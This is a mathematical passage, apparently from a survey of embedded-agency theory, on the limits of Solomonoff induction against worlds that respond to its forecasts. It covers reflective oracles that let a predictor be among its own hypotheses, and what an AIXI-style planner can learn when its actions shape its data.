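This holds even if the world is built to defeat $\rho$. In Putnam's construction, for example, the world always outputs a bit to which $\rho$ gave a probability of at most one half. Legg shows that such a sequence has a program at most a constant number of bits longer than the predictor's. If $\rho$ has a 500-bit program, then over a million steps $\rho$ loses at least a million bits, while $M$ loses at most 500, ignoring constants.

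Simple computable predictors cannot be very powerful. Legg proves that if a computable predictor eventually stops making mistakes on every sequence that a program of up to $n$ bits can generate, then its own program must be at least about $n$ bits long. $M$ has a short definition and still learns all these sequences, which is possible only because $M$ is not computable.

Putnam thought that the argument does not apply to scientific practice. Scientists propose hypotheses over time, and at each point they can use the earliest proposal that still fits the data. If anyone ever proposes the true computable hypothesis, this method will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, replies that the method has no advantage over a Bayesian mixture. If a program supplies the proposals, the whole method is computable and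 fails on some computable sequence. If the proposals come from outside, the method's success depends on what people happen to propose, and a mixture over the same proposals would succeed too. This seems right, since Putnam's construction uses only the forecasts and not how the predictor produces them.

$M$ can predict a world that contains an approximation of $M$, but the approximation itself may not be able to. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) considers a version of Solomonoff induction that uses only programs below a certain length that take at most $t$ steps per bit. Running all these programs takes more than $t$ steps per bit, so any world that contains this predictor does too. The predictor therefore gives zero probability to every world that contains it.

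### An exact copy that affects nothing observed

Suppose a sealed room contains an exact copy of $M$ whose forecasts never affect the bits that $M$ observes. The world as a whole is incomputable, but Solomonoff's theorem concerns only the probabilities of the observed bits. If a 20-bit law gives those probabilities, the bound on $M$'s errors is the same as if the room were empty.

However, $M$ has no hypothesis that describes what is in the room. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) warn in *Embedded Agency* that when the true world is not among the hypotheses, a predictor can have bounded loss and still estimate unobserved variables badly. The copy of $M$ is an extreme example of such a variable.

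The same distinction limits what Soares's example shows about prediction. A time-limited predictor cannot represent the whole world that contains it, but it may still predict its observations well if some fast program gives the right probabilities for them.

### Why M's hypotheses cannot reproduce its forecasts

After a string $x$, $M$'s forecast for a 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$. A program can approximate the numerator and the denominator from below, but the ratio of its estimates can rise or fall. Suppose its current estimates are 0.03 for $M(x1)$ and 0.05 for $M(x)$, which gives a forecast of 0.6. If it then finds more programs that print $x0$, with a total weight of 0.05, its estimate of the forecast falls to 0.03/0.10, or 0.3. If it later finds more programs that print $x1$, with a total weight of 0.10, the estimate rises to 0.13/0.20, or 0.65. The estimates still converge to the forecast, so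 the forecast is limit-computable.

A lower semicomputable hypothesis can only raise its estimate of a probability. Suppose a hypothesis makes the next bit 0 whenever $M$'s forecast for a 1 is above one half. If the first estimate of that forecast were above one half, the hypothesis would assign 0 a probability of one. If the estimate then fell to 0.3, the hypothesis would have to lower that probability, which it cannot do.

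This leaves open whether another method could approximate the forecasts from below. Leike and Hutter were the first to show that none can, using the doubled sequences on which $M$'s total loss on the copies is infinite. If $M$'s hypotheses could reproduce its forecasts, dominance would keep that loss finite.

The shorter proof, which interrupts each run of 1s once $M$ gives a high probability to another 1, is close to Putnam's original argument. As Sterkenburg explains, Putnam required only that one can compute how many more confirming observations would raise the forecast above one half, not that the forecasts themselves be computable. His argument therefore already excluded lower semicomputable forecasts that learn all computable sequences. Any such forecasts would meet his condition, because a program could keep improving its estimates until one of them exceeded one half.

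$M$'s forecasts cannot be approximated from above either, and Leike and Hutter show that the same is true of the normalised predictor $M_{\text{norm}}$.

A world that uses these forecasts can therefore fall outside $M$'s set of hypotheses, but some such worlds remain inside it. For example, a world might check $M$'s forecast at every step and output a 1 whenever the probability of a 1 is above zero. That probability is always above zero, so this world outputs 1s forever, and a very short program describes its output.

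### A world that contradicts every forecast

Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and choose a route that makes it wrong, so any map would be wrong, however much the mapmaker knew about the builders.

Putnam's construction, applied to $M$ itself, gives a world of this kind:

$$z_t=\begin{cases}0&\text{if }M(1\mid z_{<t})>\tfrac12,\\[2pt]1&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

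Leike and Hutter use this sequence to prove that $M$ is not computable. The sequence could also be the world that $M$ has to predict, and two bounds on $M$'s loss determine how well $M$ predicts it.

1. **$M$ loses at least $n$ bits in $n$ steps.** $M$'s probabilities for 0 and 1 sum to at most one, so the bit that appears always had a probability of at most one half. Multiplying these probabilities gives $M(z_{1:n})\le 2^{-n}$.
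2. **$M$ loses at most $n$ bits plus a constant.** This follows from dominance over the fair coin. Call the constant $C$.
3. **The probability of the bit that appears tends to one half.** Every step costs $M$ at least one bit, and the total excess over one bit per step never exceeds $C$. The excess at each step must therefore shrink to zero.
4. **The forecast for a 1 tends to one half.** When the next bit is a 1, this forecast is the probability in step 3. When the next bit is a 0, the forecast is above one half but at most one minus the probability of the 0, which also tends to one half.

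Whenever $M$ gives a probability of 0.4 or less to the bit that appears, it loses at least 0.32 bits more than a guesser would. If $C$ is 10 bits, this can happen at most 31 times.

The regret guarantee still holds, so no computable predictor does better than $M$ by more than a constant number of bits. But $M$'s loss is roughly the same as that of always forecasting one half. Changing the universal machine does not help, because in a world that contradicts one universal predictor, all the others also lose about one bit per step.

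$M$'s forecasts converge to one half, so they fail to converge to the true probability of each bit, which is always zero or one. The world follows a one-line deterministic rule that $M$ never learns, although someone who knew $M$'s forecasts could use the rule to predict every bit with certainty.

The forecasts also fail a simple test of calibration, that events given a probability of, say, 50% should happen about half the time. The sequence $z$ is random in Martin-Löf's sense, since $M$ never beats the fair coin on it, so about half its bits are 0s. Yet the next bit is always 0 when $M$ gives a 1 a probability slightly above one half, and always 1 when $M$ gives a 1 a probability of one half or slightly less. Legg credits Philip Dawid with pointing out that every statistical forecasting system has sequences on which it is not calibrated.

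### Worlds that respond by degrees

Most forecasts change the chance of an event without reversing it. Let $p$ be the forecast for a 1, and suppose that the next bit is then a 1 with probability $g(p)$. The function $g$ is the world's response rule. A forecast is correct if it equals the probability that results from it, so the correct forecasts are the solutions of

$$g(p)=p.$$

In the examples below, the predictor is $M_{\text{norm}}$, whose two probabilities always sum to one.

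| Response rule | Correct forecasts | What $M_{\text{norm}}$'s forecasts do |
|---|---|---|
| The chance matches the forecast: $g(p)=p$ | All | They are always correct |
| Some drivers avoid a jam: $g(p)=0.9-0.5p$ | 0.6 | They tend to 0.6 |
| The chance is the reverse of the forecast: $g(p)=1-p$ | One half | They tend to one half |
| A sharp switch: 1 if $p\le\tfrac12$, otherwise 0 | None | They tend to one half, which is wrong |

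If $g(p)=p$, any predictor is always right, so its accuracy doesn't measure its skill. When the predictor is $M_{\text{norm}}$, the source has the same probabilities as $M_{\text{norm}}$, and no lower semicomputable hypothesis can match them. So a source can be outside the set of hypotheses without causing any error.

In the traffic example, the chance of a jam is 90% if the service forecasts 0% and 40% if it forecasts 100%. The only correct forecast is 60%, which makes the chance of a jam 60%. Every continuous response rule has at least one correct forecast. The response cannot be below the forecast at $p=0$ or above it at $p=1$, so a continuous curve must meet the line $g(p)=p$ somewhere. The sharp switch has no correct forecast because its response jumps from above the line to below it without meeting it.

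The existence of a correct forecast does not guarantee that a predictor will find it. For rules under which the chance never rises with the forecast, dominance is enough to show that $M_{\text{norm}}$ does. Let $p^*$ be the point where the rule crosses the line, and suppose that it is computable. If the forecast is above $p^*$, the actual chance is $p^*$ or lower, and if the forecast is below $p^*$, the chance is $p^*$ or higher. Either way, someone who always forecasts $p^*$ is closer to the truth and expects a smaller loss. The difference in expected loss, measured with natural logarithms, is at least $2(p-p^*)^2$ at each step. By dominance, the total difference over all time is at most about $K(p^*)\ln 2$, where $K(p^*)$ is the description length of a coin with that bias, so

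$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\big[(p_t-p^*)^2\big]\ \le\ \tfrac12\ln 2\cdot K(p^*)+\text{constant}.$$

Solomonoff's theorem gives the same bound for an ordinary coin with bias $p^*$. If a coin with a bias of 0.6 takes 20 bits to describe, the total expected squared distance of the traffic forecasts from 0.6 is at most about 7, ignoring constants.

Whether the forecasts also become correct depends on whether the rule is continuous at $p^*$. In the traffic example, a forecast within 0.01 of 0.6 gives a chance within 0.005 of 0.6, so the error shrinks as the forecasts converge. A steeper rule magnifies small errors. If the chance of a 1 falls in a straight line from one to zero as the forecast rises from 0.49 to 0.51, a forecast of 0.505 gives a chance of 0.25. The forecasts still become correct under this rule, but with the sharp switch they never do, unless something randomises when the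 forecast is exactly one half. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, obtain one half as the solution in this way.

A predictor cannot tell from the bits alone which kind of world produced them. On a fair coin, in the world with $g(p)=1-p$ and in the world with the sharp switch, $M_{\text{norm}}$'s total loss after $n$ steps stays within a constant of $n$ bits, with probability one where chance is involved. All three produce Martin-Löf random sequences, so no effective betting strategy can distinguish them. The three worlds differ in what would have happened after a different forecast. Demski and Garrabrant note that low loss does not guarantee that a predictor identifies causes, and here even perfect knowledge of the fair-coin probabilities would leave the cause unknown.

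When the chance rises with the forecast, the argument from dominance no longer works, because the actual chance may lie on the same side of $p^*$ as the forecast. There may also be several correct forecasts. Suppose a predictor forecasts the probability $p$ that a bank will fail, and depositors respond in a way that makes the actual chance $g(p)=p^2(3-2p)$. Forecasts of zero, one half and one are all correct. A forecast of 0.6 leads to a chance of about 0.65, and a forecast of 0.4 to about 0.35, so the response moves the chance further from one half than the forecast was. Two predictors that start on opposite sides of one half can therefore help to bring about different outcomes, and the resulting data can support each of them.

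### Predictors that forecast one another

With several predictors, a forecast has to be correct given the other forecasts, which may depend on it in turn. Suppose that two drivers each choose every morning between a bridge and a tunnel, and that each wants to avoid the other. Driver A forecasts with probability $p$ that B will take the bridge, and B forecasts with probability $q$ that A will. If each takes the bridge with a probability of one minus their own forecast, both forecasts are correct when

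$$p=1-q.$$

Two drivers, A and B, each forecast the probability that the other will take the bridge. A driver who forecasts 0.9 takes the bridge a tenth of the time, and a driver who forecasts 0.1 takes it nine-tenths of the time. If A forecasts 0.9 and B forecasts 0.1, both are right, and the same is true if they swap forecasts. But if both forecast 0.9, each takes the bridge only a tenth of the time, and both are wrong. So each driver can use a forecasting method that would be right about some other partner and still be wrong about this one.

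If A instead wants to meet B, and takes the bridge with probability $p$, the correct forecasts satisfy $q=p$ and $p=1-q$, so both must be one half. But if A always goes where B is more likely to be, and B always goes where A is less likely to be, no pair of forecasts is correct without some randomisation.

The drivers cannot find the answer by simulating each other. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if each runs the other's program, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on without end. Two copies of $M$ would avoid this loop only because $M$ is a mathematical definition, not a procedure that anyone carries out. But each copy's forecasts would still be outside the other's set of hypotheses, so a driver who acts on those forecasts could be outside it too.

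Demski and Garrabrant also note that in ordinary learning, the assumption that the true world is among the learner's hypotheses is usually consistent, though it may be mistaken. With several learners, it may be inconsistent to assume that each one's hypotheses include the others, because what the others do depends on what those hypotheses are.

### A world larger than the predictor

Soares observes that Solomonoff induction succeeds by being larger than its environment. It considers every program, and by assumption one of them is the real environment. A predictor inside the world cannot do this, because running a complete model of the world would mean running a model of itself along with everything else. Soares concludes that such a predictor has to reason about environments it cannot compute.

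Demski and Garrabrant say that their main concern is the size of the predictor, and that an incomputable world is only an illustration. This seems the right way to read the contrarian sequence. Nobody will build a machine that contradicts $M$, since it would need $M$'s exact forecasts, but Fallenstein and colleagues remark that one could do the same to a real-world predictor. Legg notes that the argument still works if we count time or memory instead of program length, because reversing a single bit takes very little of either. If a predictor computes for an hour per forecast, a world that can compute for slightly longer can contradict it.

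A predictor can have all the information it needs and still be unable to compute what follows from it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent much smaller than the world could know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions, yet only approximate their consequences. Similarly, the contrarian sequence has a short definition, and the difficulty lies entirely in computing it. Fallenstein and colleagues conclude that real predictors will therefore need some way to be uncertain about mathematical facts, including facts about what other predictors will forecast.

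Giving the predictor an ordinary oracle does not help. Kusum notes that the mismatch between the predictor's hypotheses and its forecasts remains with any deterministic oracle.

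## Can a set of hypotheses include its own predictor?

The sharp switch has a correct forecast only if something randomises when the forecast is exactly one half. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) builds that randomness into an oracle. The oracle answers questions about the output probabilities of machines that can consult the oracle itself, which no ordinary oracle can do. When a question falls exactly on the boundary between yes and no, the oracle may answer at random. A universal predictor with access to this oracle can be one of its own hypotheses.

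### Questions about machines that use the same oracle

A machine here is a program that reads a history of bits, may flip coins and consult the oracle, and then either outputs one bit or runs forever. Running it again after each new bit produces a sequence.

A question to the oracle has three parts: a machine $T$, a history $x$ and a rational threshold $p$. It asks whether $T$ outputs a 1 after $x$ with probability greater than $p$. (The original version leaves out the history, which one can build into the machine.) Write $\lambda_T(b\mid x)$ for the probability that $T$, using the oracle, outputs $b$ after $x$. The oracle is reflective if, for every question,

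- it always says yes when $\lambda_T(1\mid x)>p$, and
- it always says no when $\lambda_T(0\mid x)>1-p$.

For example, if a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, the oracle must answer yes at a threshold of 0.69 and no at 0.71. At exactly 0.7 it may give either answer, or answer yes with some fixed probability, making a fresh draw each time.

### A machine that does the opposite

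A machine $D$ can query the oracle about whether $D$ itself outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. $D$ can refer to itself in the query because, by a theorem of Stephen Kleene, a program can always obtain its own source code.

Let $a$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that $D$ outputs 1 with probability $1-a$. If $a$ were below one half, $D$ would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time, making $a=1$. If $a$ were above one half, the oracle would have to answer no every time, making $a=0$. Both cases are contradictions, so $a$ is one half. $D$ then outputs each bit half the time, which puts the question exactly on the boundary, where the definition allows random answers. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out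 that every reflective oracle must treat $D$ this way.

The oracle's random answers can be biased. Suppose a machine queries the oracle twice with the same question about itself, and outputs 1 exactly when both answers are no. If the oracle returns yes with probability $a$, the machine outputs 1 with probability $(1-a)^2$. This must again be one half, so $a = 1-1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.29.

Some machines have several consistent answers. If a machine queries the oracle once with the question and follows the answer, the oracle may always return yes, always return no, or return yes half the time.

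The oracle also settles the case of two drivers where A takes the route B is more likely to take, and B takes the route A is less likely to take. Each driver asks the oracle about the other instead of simulating the other. The oracle's answers are consistent only if both drivers take the bridge half the time.

### Why such an oracle exists

The oracle's answers have to fit the machines' outputs, which depend on those answers. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano use a fixed-point theorem to prove that some set of answers fits the outputs of all the machines at once.

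1. **List the unknowns.** For every question, let $a$ be the probability that the oracle says yes. For every machine at every stage of its computation, let $v$ be a number that is meant to be the probability that it will output 1.
2. **Link the values of $v$ to each other.** When a machine takes an ordinary step, its $v$ equals the $v$ of the state it moves to. At a coin flip, $v$ is the average over the two possible next states. When the machine consults the oracle, $v$ is also an average, weighted by $a$. When it halts, $v$ is 1 or 0, according to its output.
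3. **Link the answers to $v$.** For a question with threshold $p$, set $a=1$ if $v>p$ and $a=0$ if $v<p$. If $v=p$, allow any $a$ from 0 to 1.
4. **Find a solution.** Start from any assignment of numbers to the unknowns and apply the rules, which gives a set of new assignments. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Ky Fan extended to infinitely many unknowns, implies that some assignment is among its own results. This assignment obeys all the rules.

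The theorem requires step 3 to allow every value of $a$ when $v = p$. Otherwise, the answer would jump from no to yes as $v$ passes $p$, and there might be no solution, as with the sharp switch.

In the solution, $v$ is at least the probability that the machine outputs 1 and at most the probability that it does not output 0. If the machine always halts with a bit, these bounds are equal, so $v$ is the probability that it outputs 1.

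Fallenstein and colleagues also give a constructive proof for some finite sets of questions. Suppose there are $n$ questions, and the machines in them consult the oracle at most $B$ times each, only about questions on the list. One can then design a game with $n(2B+1)$ players in which every Nash equilibrium supplies a consistent set of answers. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The game has three players for the machine $D$ and five for the machine that asks twice.

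### Finding a probability by binary search

A machine can use the oracle to find another machine's output probability by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. If the probability is 0.7, the oracle answers yes when asked whether it is above 1/2, no for 3/4 and yes for 5/8, which places it between 0.625 and 0.75. Ten questions narrow the range to less than 0.001. If a threshold equals the probability, the answer may be random, but the search converges to the probability either way because it is an endpoint of both halves.

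The search needs only the other machine's source code and never runs it, so two machines can look up each other's probabilities without an endless loop. The search can show that a probability is extremely close to one half, but never that it is exactly one half. A machine that could detect a probability of exactly one half could contradict the oracle.

Conversely, a machine that can compute a probability $q$ to any precision can output a 1 with exactly that probability. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time, while refining its estimate of $q$. With probability one, it eventually determines which of the two is larger. It then stops, and outputs a 1 if $q$ is larger and a 0 otherwise. So if a machine with the oracle can compute a set of forecasts to any precision, another can produce bits with exactly those probabilities.

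### Machines that never answer

Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever. The definition requires the oracle to answer yes at thresholds below 0.5 and no at thresholds above 0.8, and doesn't constrain its answer in between.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) require the oracle to switch from yes to no at a single point $q$ in this range. They treat the machine as forecasting a 1 with probability $q$ and a 0 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ is 0.6, the oracle has assigned 0.1 of the lost probability to 1 and 0.2 to 0. Leike and colleagues let the oracle randomise anywhere in the range, so a binary search can end at different points, and they use the average.

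In both versions the completed forecasts sum to one, so every machine defines a measure. This completed measure gives each string at least as much probability as the machine does. If the machine always halts and outputs a bit, the two probabilities are equal.

### A mixture that is one of its own hypotheses

For a fixed reflective oracle, let the hypotheses be the completed measures of all machines that can use it. A program can list these machines, and a machine with the oracle can compute each hypothesis's probabilities to any precision. But a program can only approximate the probabilities of $M$'s hypotheses from below, which is why $M$'s forecasts fall outside its own class.

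If the hypotheses' weights are computable and sum to one, as with $1/(i(i+1))$ for the $i$-th machine, a machine with the oracle can compute the mixture's forecasts to any precision and output bits with those probabilities. The mixture is therefore one of its own hypotheses.

Solomonoff's weights, $2^{-K(\nu)}$, bring the old difficulty back, because one can only approximate them from below. Wyeth and colleagues deal with this by constructing a machine $Q$ that consults the oracle about itself. Let $\xi$ be the completed measure of $Q$. After a history $x$, the machine outputs the bit $b$ with probability

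$$\lambda_Q(b\mid x)=\frac{\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(xb)}{\xi(x)}.$$

$Q$ can approximate the numerator from below. It can compute the denominator to any precision by querying the oracle about its own forecasts on shorter histories. It can therefore approximate the fraction from below, which is enough to draw a bit with the right probability. If the fractions for 0 and 1 sum to less than one, $Q$ runs forever with the remaining probability, which the oracle then assigns.

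Completion never lowers a probability, so for every string $x$, bit $b$ and hypothesis $\mu$,

$$\xi(xb)=\xi(x)\,\xi(b\mid x)\ \ge\ \xi(x)\,\lambda_Q(b\mid x)=\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(xb)\ \ge\ 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(xb).$$

This is dominance again, but now the predictor that dominates the class is also a member of it. $\xi$ is the reflective predictor.

Suppose, for example, that $\xi(x)=0.10$ and that the weighted sums for $x0$ and $x1$ are 0.05 and 0.03. Then $Q$ outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and 1 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle might raise these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, which gives $\xi(x0)=0.06$ and $\xi(x1)=0.04$, both above the weighted sums. Solomonoff's rescaling would preserve the ratio of the two probabilities and give 0.625 and 0.375, but the oracle need not preserve it.

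$\xi$ also dominates $M$. If we replace the sum in the formula for $Q$ with the single term $M(xb)$, and $\xi(x)$ with the new machine's own completed measure, the same argument shows that this measure is at least as large as $M$ on every string. The measure belongs to the class, so $\xi$ dominates it, and hence $M$. Predicting with $\xi$ instead of $M$ therefore adds at most a constant number of bits to the total log loss on any sequence.

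### Worlds that respond to the predictor's forecasts

Kusum proves that if a program can compute a hypothesis's probabilities from the forecasts of any member of the class, that hypothesis also belongs to the class. Since $\xi$ is a member, worlds that respond to its forecasts in a computable way are among its hypotheses. All four steps of Solomonoff's convergence proof then apply to them.

This covers some worlds where the earlier argument from dominance failed. In the bank example, the chance of failure rises with the forecast, but Solomonoff's bound on the total expected squared error still holds for $\xi$. So with probability one, every forecast after some point is close to one of the three correct values, zero, one half or one. The theorem does not determine which of them the forecasts approach.

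The class also contains a contrarian world, which queries the oracle at each step about whether $\xi$ gives a 1 a probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Whenever the forecast is not exactly one half, the next bit is certain, but $\xi$ gives it a probability below one half and so loses more than one bit, while the true hypothesis loses nothing. For a 20-bit world, the total expected excess loss is at most 20 bits, ignoring constants. The expected number of forecasts that differ from one half is therefore at most 20, and with probability one, all forecasts are exactly one half from some point on. The actual chance of a 1 also tends to one half.

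The forecasts can be exactly one half because the oracle's random answers adjust to make them so. Suppose that, in a simple mixture, the contrarian world holds a fifth of the weight and the other hypotheses together give a 1 a probability of 0.55. If the oracle says yes with probability $a$, the mixture's forecast for a 1 is

$$0.2\,(1-a)+0.8\times0.55.$$

Only $a=0.7$ is consistent, and it makes the forecast exactly one half. If the contrarian world has only 5% of the weight, no answer from the oracle can bring the forecast down to one half. The oracle then answers yes, the forecast is about 0.52, and the world outputs a 0. The contrarian hypothesis gave that 0 probability 1, so its share of the weight roughly doubles. After a few such steps, it has enough weight to keep the forecast at one half.

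### A limit-computable reflective oracle

The fixed-point proof does not show how to find a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues proved that at least one is limit-computable by describing a search for it, and Wyeth and colleagues extended the result to sequences with more than two symbols.

1. Put all possible questions in a list. A partial oracle of level $k$ gives an answer probability to each of the first $k$ questions, rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$.
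2. Test the partial oracle by running the machines in those questions for $k$ steps. Count a machine as producing no output if it takes longer or asks a question that is not yet on the list, and allow for rounding errors. Reject the partial oracle if its answers already violate the definition.
3. If it passes, look for a partial oracle of level $k+1$ that also passes and changes the earlier answers by at most $2^{-(k+1)}$. If there is none, go back and try another branch.

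Each test takes a finite time, and each partial oracle has only finitely many extensions. The search cannot run out of branches, because rounding the answers of a true reflective oracle gives an endless series of partial oracles that pass the tests. It therefore returns to each level only finitely many times, and its answers converge to those of a reflective oracle. But nobody can ever tell whether the search will later abandon its current branch.

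With this oracle, $\xi$'s forecasts are limit-computable, as $M$'s are. So by this classification, a predictor that belongs to its own class need not be harder to compute than $M$.

### Which worlds the class contains

Whichever reflective oracle we choose, the class contains every computable measure and every world that a machine can produce with the help of that oracle. Such a world may include $\xi$, other predictors that weight the same hypotheses differently, and agents that plan with these predictors' forecasts. Kusum also shows that the class has a universal predictor whose forecasts let programs compute exactly the hypotheses in the class.

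The class still omits many incomputable worlds. There are only countably many machines, so the class omits all but countably many coins with an incomputable bias. If the oracle is limit-computable, the class also omits the sequence that records which programs halt, by an argument from Leike and colleagues.

Suppose that a machine with such an oracle could decide which programs halt. It could then compute any limit-computable quantity to any precision, because whether a series of estimates will ever move by more than a given amount is a halting question. One such quantity is the probability that the oracle answers yes to a question about the machine itself. The machine could compute this probability without asking the question and then do the opposite with certainty, so no answer would be consistent. Therefore no machine with such an oracle can decide which programs halt, and the class must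 also omit the digits of $\Omega$, because they would settle the halting questions.

The class also excludes a more powerful contrarian world, which uses a halting oracle to compute $\xi$'s forecasts and generates each bit to contradict them. The same construction works against any limit-computable predictor. $\xi$'s loss in this world would grow without limit, so the world cannot be in the class, where dominance would keep the loss bounded.

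The table compares $M$'s hypotheses with those of $\xi$ when the oracle is limit-computable. In the second to fourth rows, "the predictor" means $M$ in one column and $\xi$ in the other.

| World | Among $M$'s hypotheses? | Among $\xi$'s hypotheses? |
|---|---|---|
| Any computable measure | Yes | Yes |
| The chance of a 1 is a computable function of the predictor's forecast | Not in general | Yes |
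| A contrarian that asks the reflective oracle about the predictor | Not in general | Yes |
| A contrarian that computes the forecasts with a halting oracle | No | No |
| Which programs halt | No | No |
| Digits of $\Omega$ | No | No |
| Coins with an incomputable bias | None | At most countably many |

Other reflective oracles give different classes. Wyeth and colleagues show that every measure is in the class for some reflective oracle. They start with a machine that always runs forever. The oracle can complete this machine's forecasts in any way, so it can make them match the chosen measure, even one that gives probability one to the sequence of halting answers. An oracle that did this for the halting answers would not be limit-computable, and no single oracle can do it for every measure. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any incomputable measure is in the class for every reflective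 oracle.

### An oracle that answers only about the mixture

The oracle can assign lost probability arbitrarily, so part of $\xi$'s forecast may be unrelated to the simplicity of the hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers questions about only one object, a universal mixture $\rho$ over machines that use the same oracle. Given a bit $b$, a threshold $p$ and a history $h$, the oracle answers whether $\rho(b\mid h) > p$. It may answer at random only when $\rho(b\mid h) = p$.

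If a machine in the mixture runs forever, the probability it loses is assigned to neither bit, so $\rho$'s forecasts may sum to less than one, as $M$'s do. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists for every universal set of weights that a program can approximate from below. They also prove that $\rho$'s forecasts converge to the true probabilities in every world that one of its machines produces.

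However, they require a machine to set a limit on its questions to the oracle before each output bit, and to calculate that limit without consulting the oracle. Their existence proof relies on this restriction. A machine can still find $\rho$'s forecasts to any precision that it sets in advance, because it can work out how many questions the binary search will need. But the procedure for outputting a 1 with exactly a given probability has no such limit, since the random number may stay too close to the target for any number of steps. A world that responds to $\rho$ may therefore have to use rounded forecasts, although the rounding can become finer over time. Agents that plan with $\rho$ also have to approximate, because they face a similar restriction.

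The second drawback is that the oracle is tied to one set of weights. Every predictor that uses it must start with the same prior, whereas predictors with different priors can share a reflective oracle. Meulemans and colleagues also do not know whether the weights determine $\rho$ uniquely.

They present their inductor as an alternative with different trade-offs, and acknowledge that the lost probability barely weakens the guarantees of a reflective oracle. If the true world always produces a next bit, the convergence theorem and the bound on total loss hold for $\xi$ however the oracle completes other machines. The inductor seems better for keeping Solomonoff's preference for simplicity, while the reflective oracle seems better for a world of predictors that disagree at the start.

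### The cost of consistency

The arbitrary completion is a more serious problem for someone who uses $K(\nu)$ to measure simplicity. Suppose some 10-bit program runs forever on every history. An oracle could complete its forecasts to match any infinite sequence, and $\xi$ would then lose at most about 10 bits on that sequence, however complicated it is. A badly chosen universal machine can also give a complicated law a short program, but only if the law is computable. The regret bound holds in both cases, but we can infer less about the world from its constants.

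The choice of oracle matters even when every machine halts. The machine that outputs whatever the oracle predicts it will output can output 1 always, never or half the time, depending on the oracle. The definition of a reflective oracle allows all three, so two reflective oracles can give opposite answers about the same program. When a forecast helps bring about what it forecasts, the answer may depend on the oracle rather than on anything in the description of the world.

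All parties must consult the same oracle, which coordinates their choices before they act. Suppose that two drivers each want to go wherever the other is more likely to be. Under one reflective oracle, both may take the bridge, and under another, both may take the tunnel. If one driver consults the first oracle and the other consults the second, they miss each other and both forecasts are wrong.

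Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for independent players. They find it more reasonable for an agent predicting itself, which can use the same oracle for its beliefs about itself and the world. More speculatively, they suggest that members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind might share something similar. The convergence theorem holds whenever the world's law is in the class, even if nothing in the world uses the oracle. Every computable law is in the class.

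Neither device reduces the computation required. A limit-computable oracle can change its current answers at any time, and a bounded predictor inside the world cannot wait for them to settle. Fallenstein and colleagues accept that real agents have limited computing power, and suggest that studying perfect reasoners inside their own worlds can help show which difficulties come from that limit and which come from being part of the world. $\xi$ learns to predict the contrarian world as well as the oracle's random answers allow, so a predictor's hypotheses can include a world that responds to it. But a contrarian that computes slightly longer than a bounded predictor can still defeat it, because the predictor has no oracle whose answers adjust to both of them.

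## What can an AIXI-style planner still count on when its own actions are part of the data?

A slot machine has two levers. The left one gives a reward of 1 with an incomputable probability near 0.3, and the right one with an incomputable probability near 0.7. No environment in AIXI's mixture has exactly these odds. A predictor without a true hypothesis risks only log loss, but a planner also risks losing reward because it chooses actions by their predicted results.

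### What experience corrects

The regret bound on AIXI's forecasts of its percepts holds whatever the agent does and whatever produces the percepts. If AIXI pulls the left lever a million times, its total log loss exceeds that of someone who knows the odds by at most 11 bits plus a constant, as with the coin of incomputable bias.

The same bound limits errors in forecasting reward, but only for the policy the agent actually follows. Let $V$ be that policy's true expected average reward over the next $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, and let $\hat V$ be the mixture's forecast of it.

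1. Divide the first $n$ steps into blocks of $H$ steps. At the start of a block, $V$ and $\hat V$ differ by at most the total variation distance between the true and forecast distributions over what happens in the block. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event.
2. By Pinsker's inequality, the square of this distance is at most half the relative entropy between the two distributions.
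3. The policy's own action probabilities are the same in both distributions and cancel out. The expected relative entropies therefore add up to $G_n\ln 2$, where $G_n$ is the agent's expected extra log loss on percepts, in bits.

The expected squared error in value, averaged over the $n/H$ blocks, is therefore at most

$$\frac{\ln 2}{2}\cdot\frac{H\,G_n}{n}.$$

For a million pulls of the left lever and a horizon of 100 steps, this gives a typical error of about 0.02, ignoring the constant. The average error goes to zero whenever $G_n$ grows more slowly than $n$. If the environment is one of the hypotheses, the forecast value of the agent's own policy converges to the true value with probability one. Hutter proved this result, and Leike and colleagues extended it to agents with reflective oracles.

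No such bound exists for the right lever if the agent never pulls it. Suppose 99% of the prior weight is on hypotheses in which pulling the right lever ends all rewards forever, and the rest is on hypotheses in which it is harmless. Pulling it seems worth at most 0.01, while the left lever yields 0.3. Both kinds of hypothesis give the same probabilities for the left lever, so pulling that lever never changes the 99-to-1 odds. The agent therefore stays with the left lever and never learns that the right one yields 0.7. Leike and colleagues call this kind of prior dogmatic. It can make an agent follow almost any computable policy forever, provided that the rewards the agent expects from the policy never fall too low.

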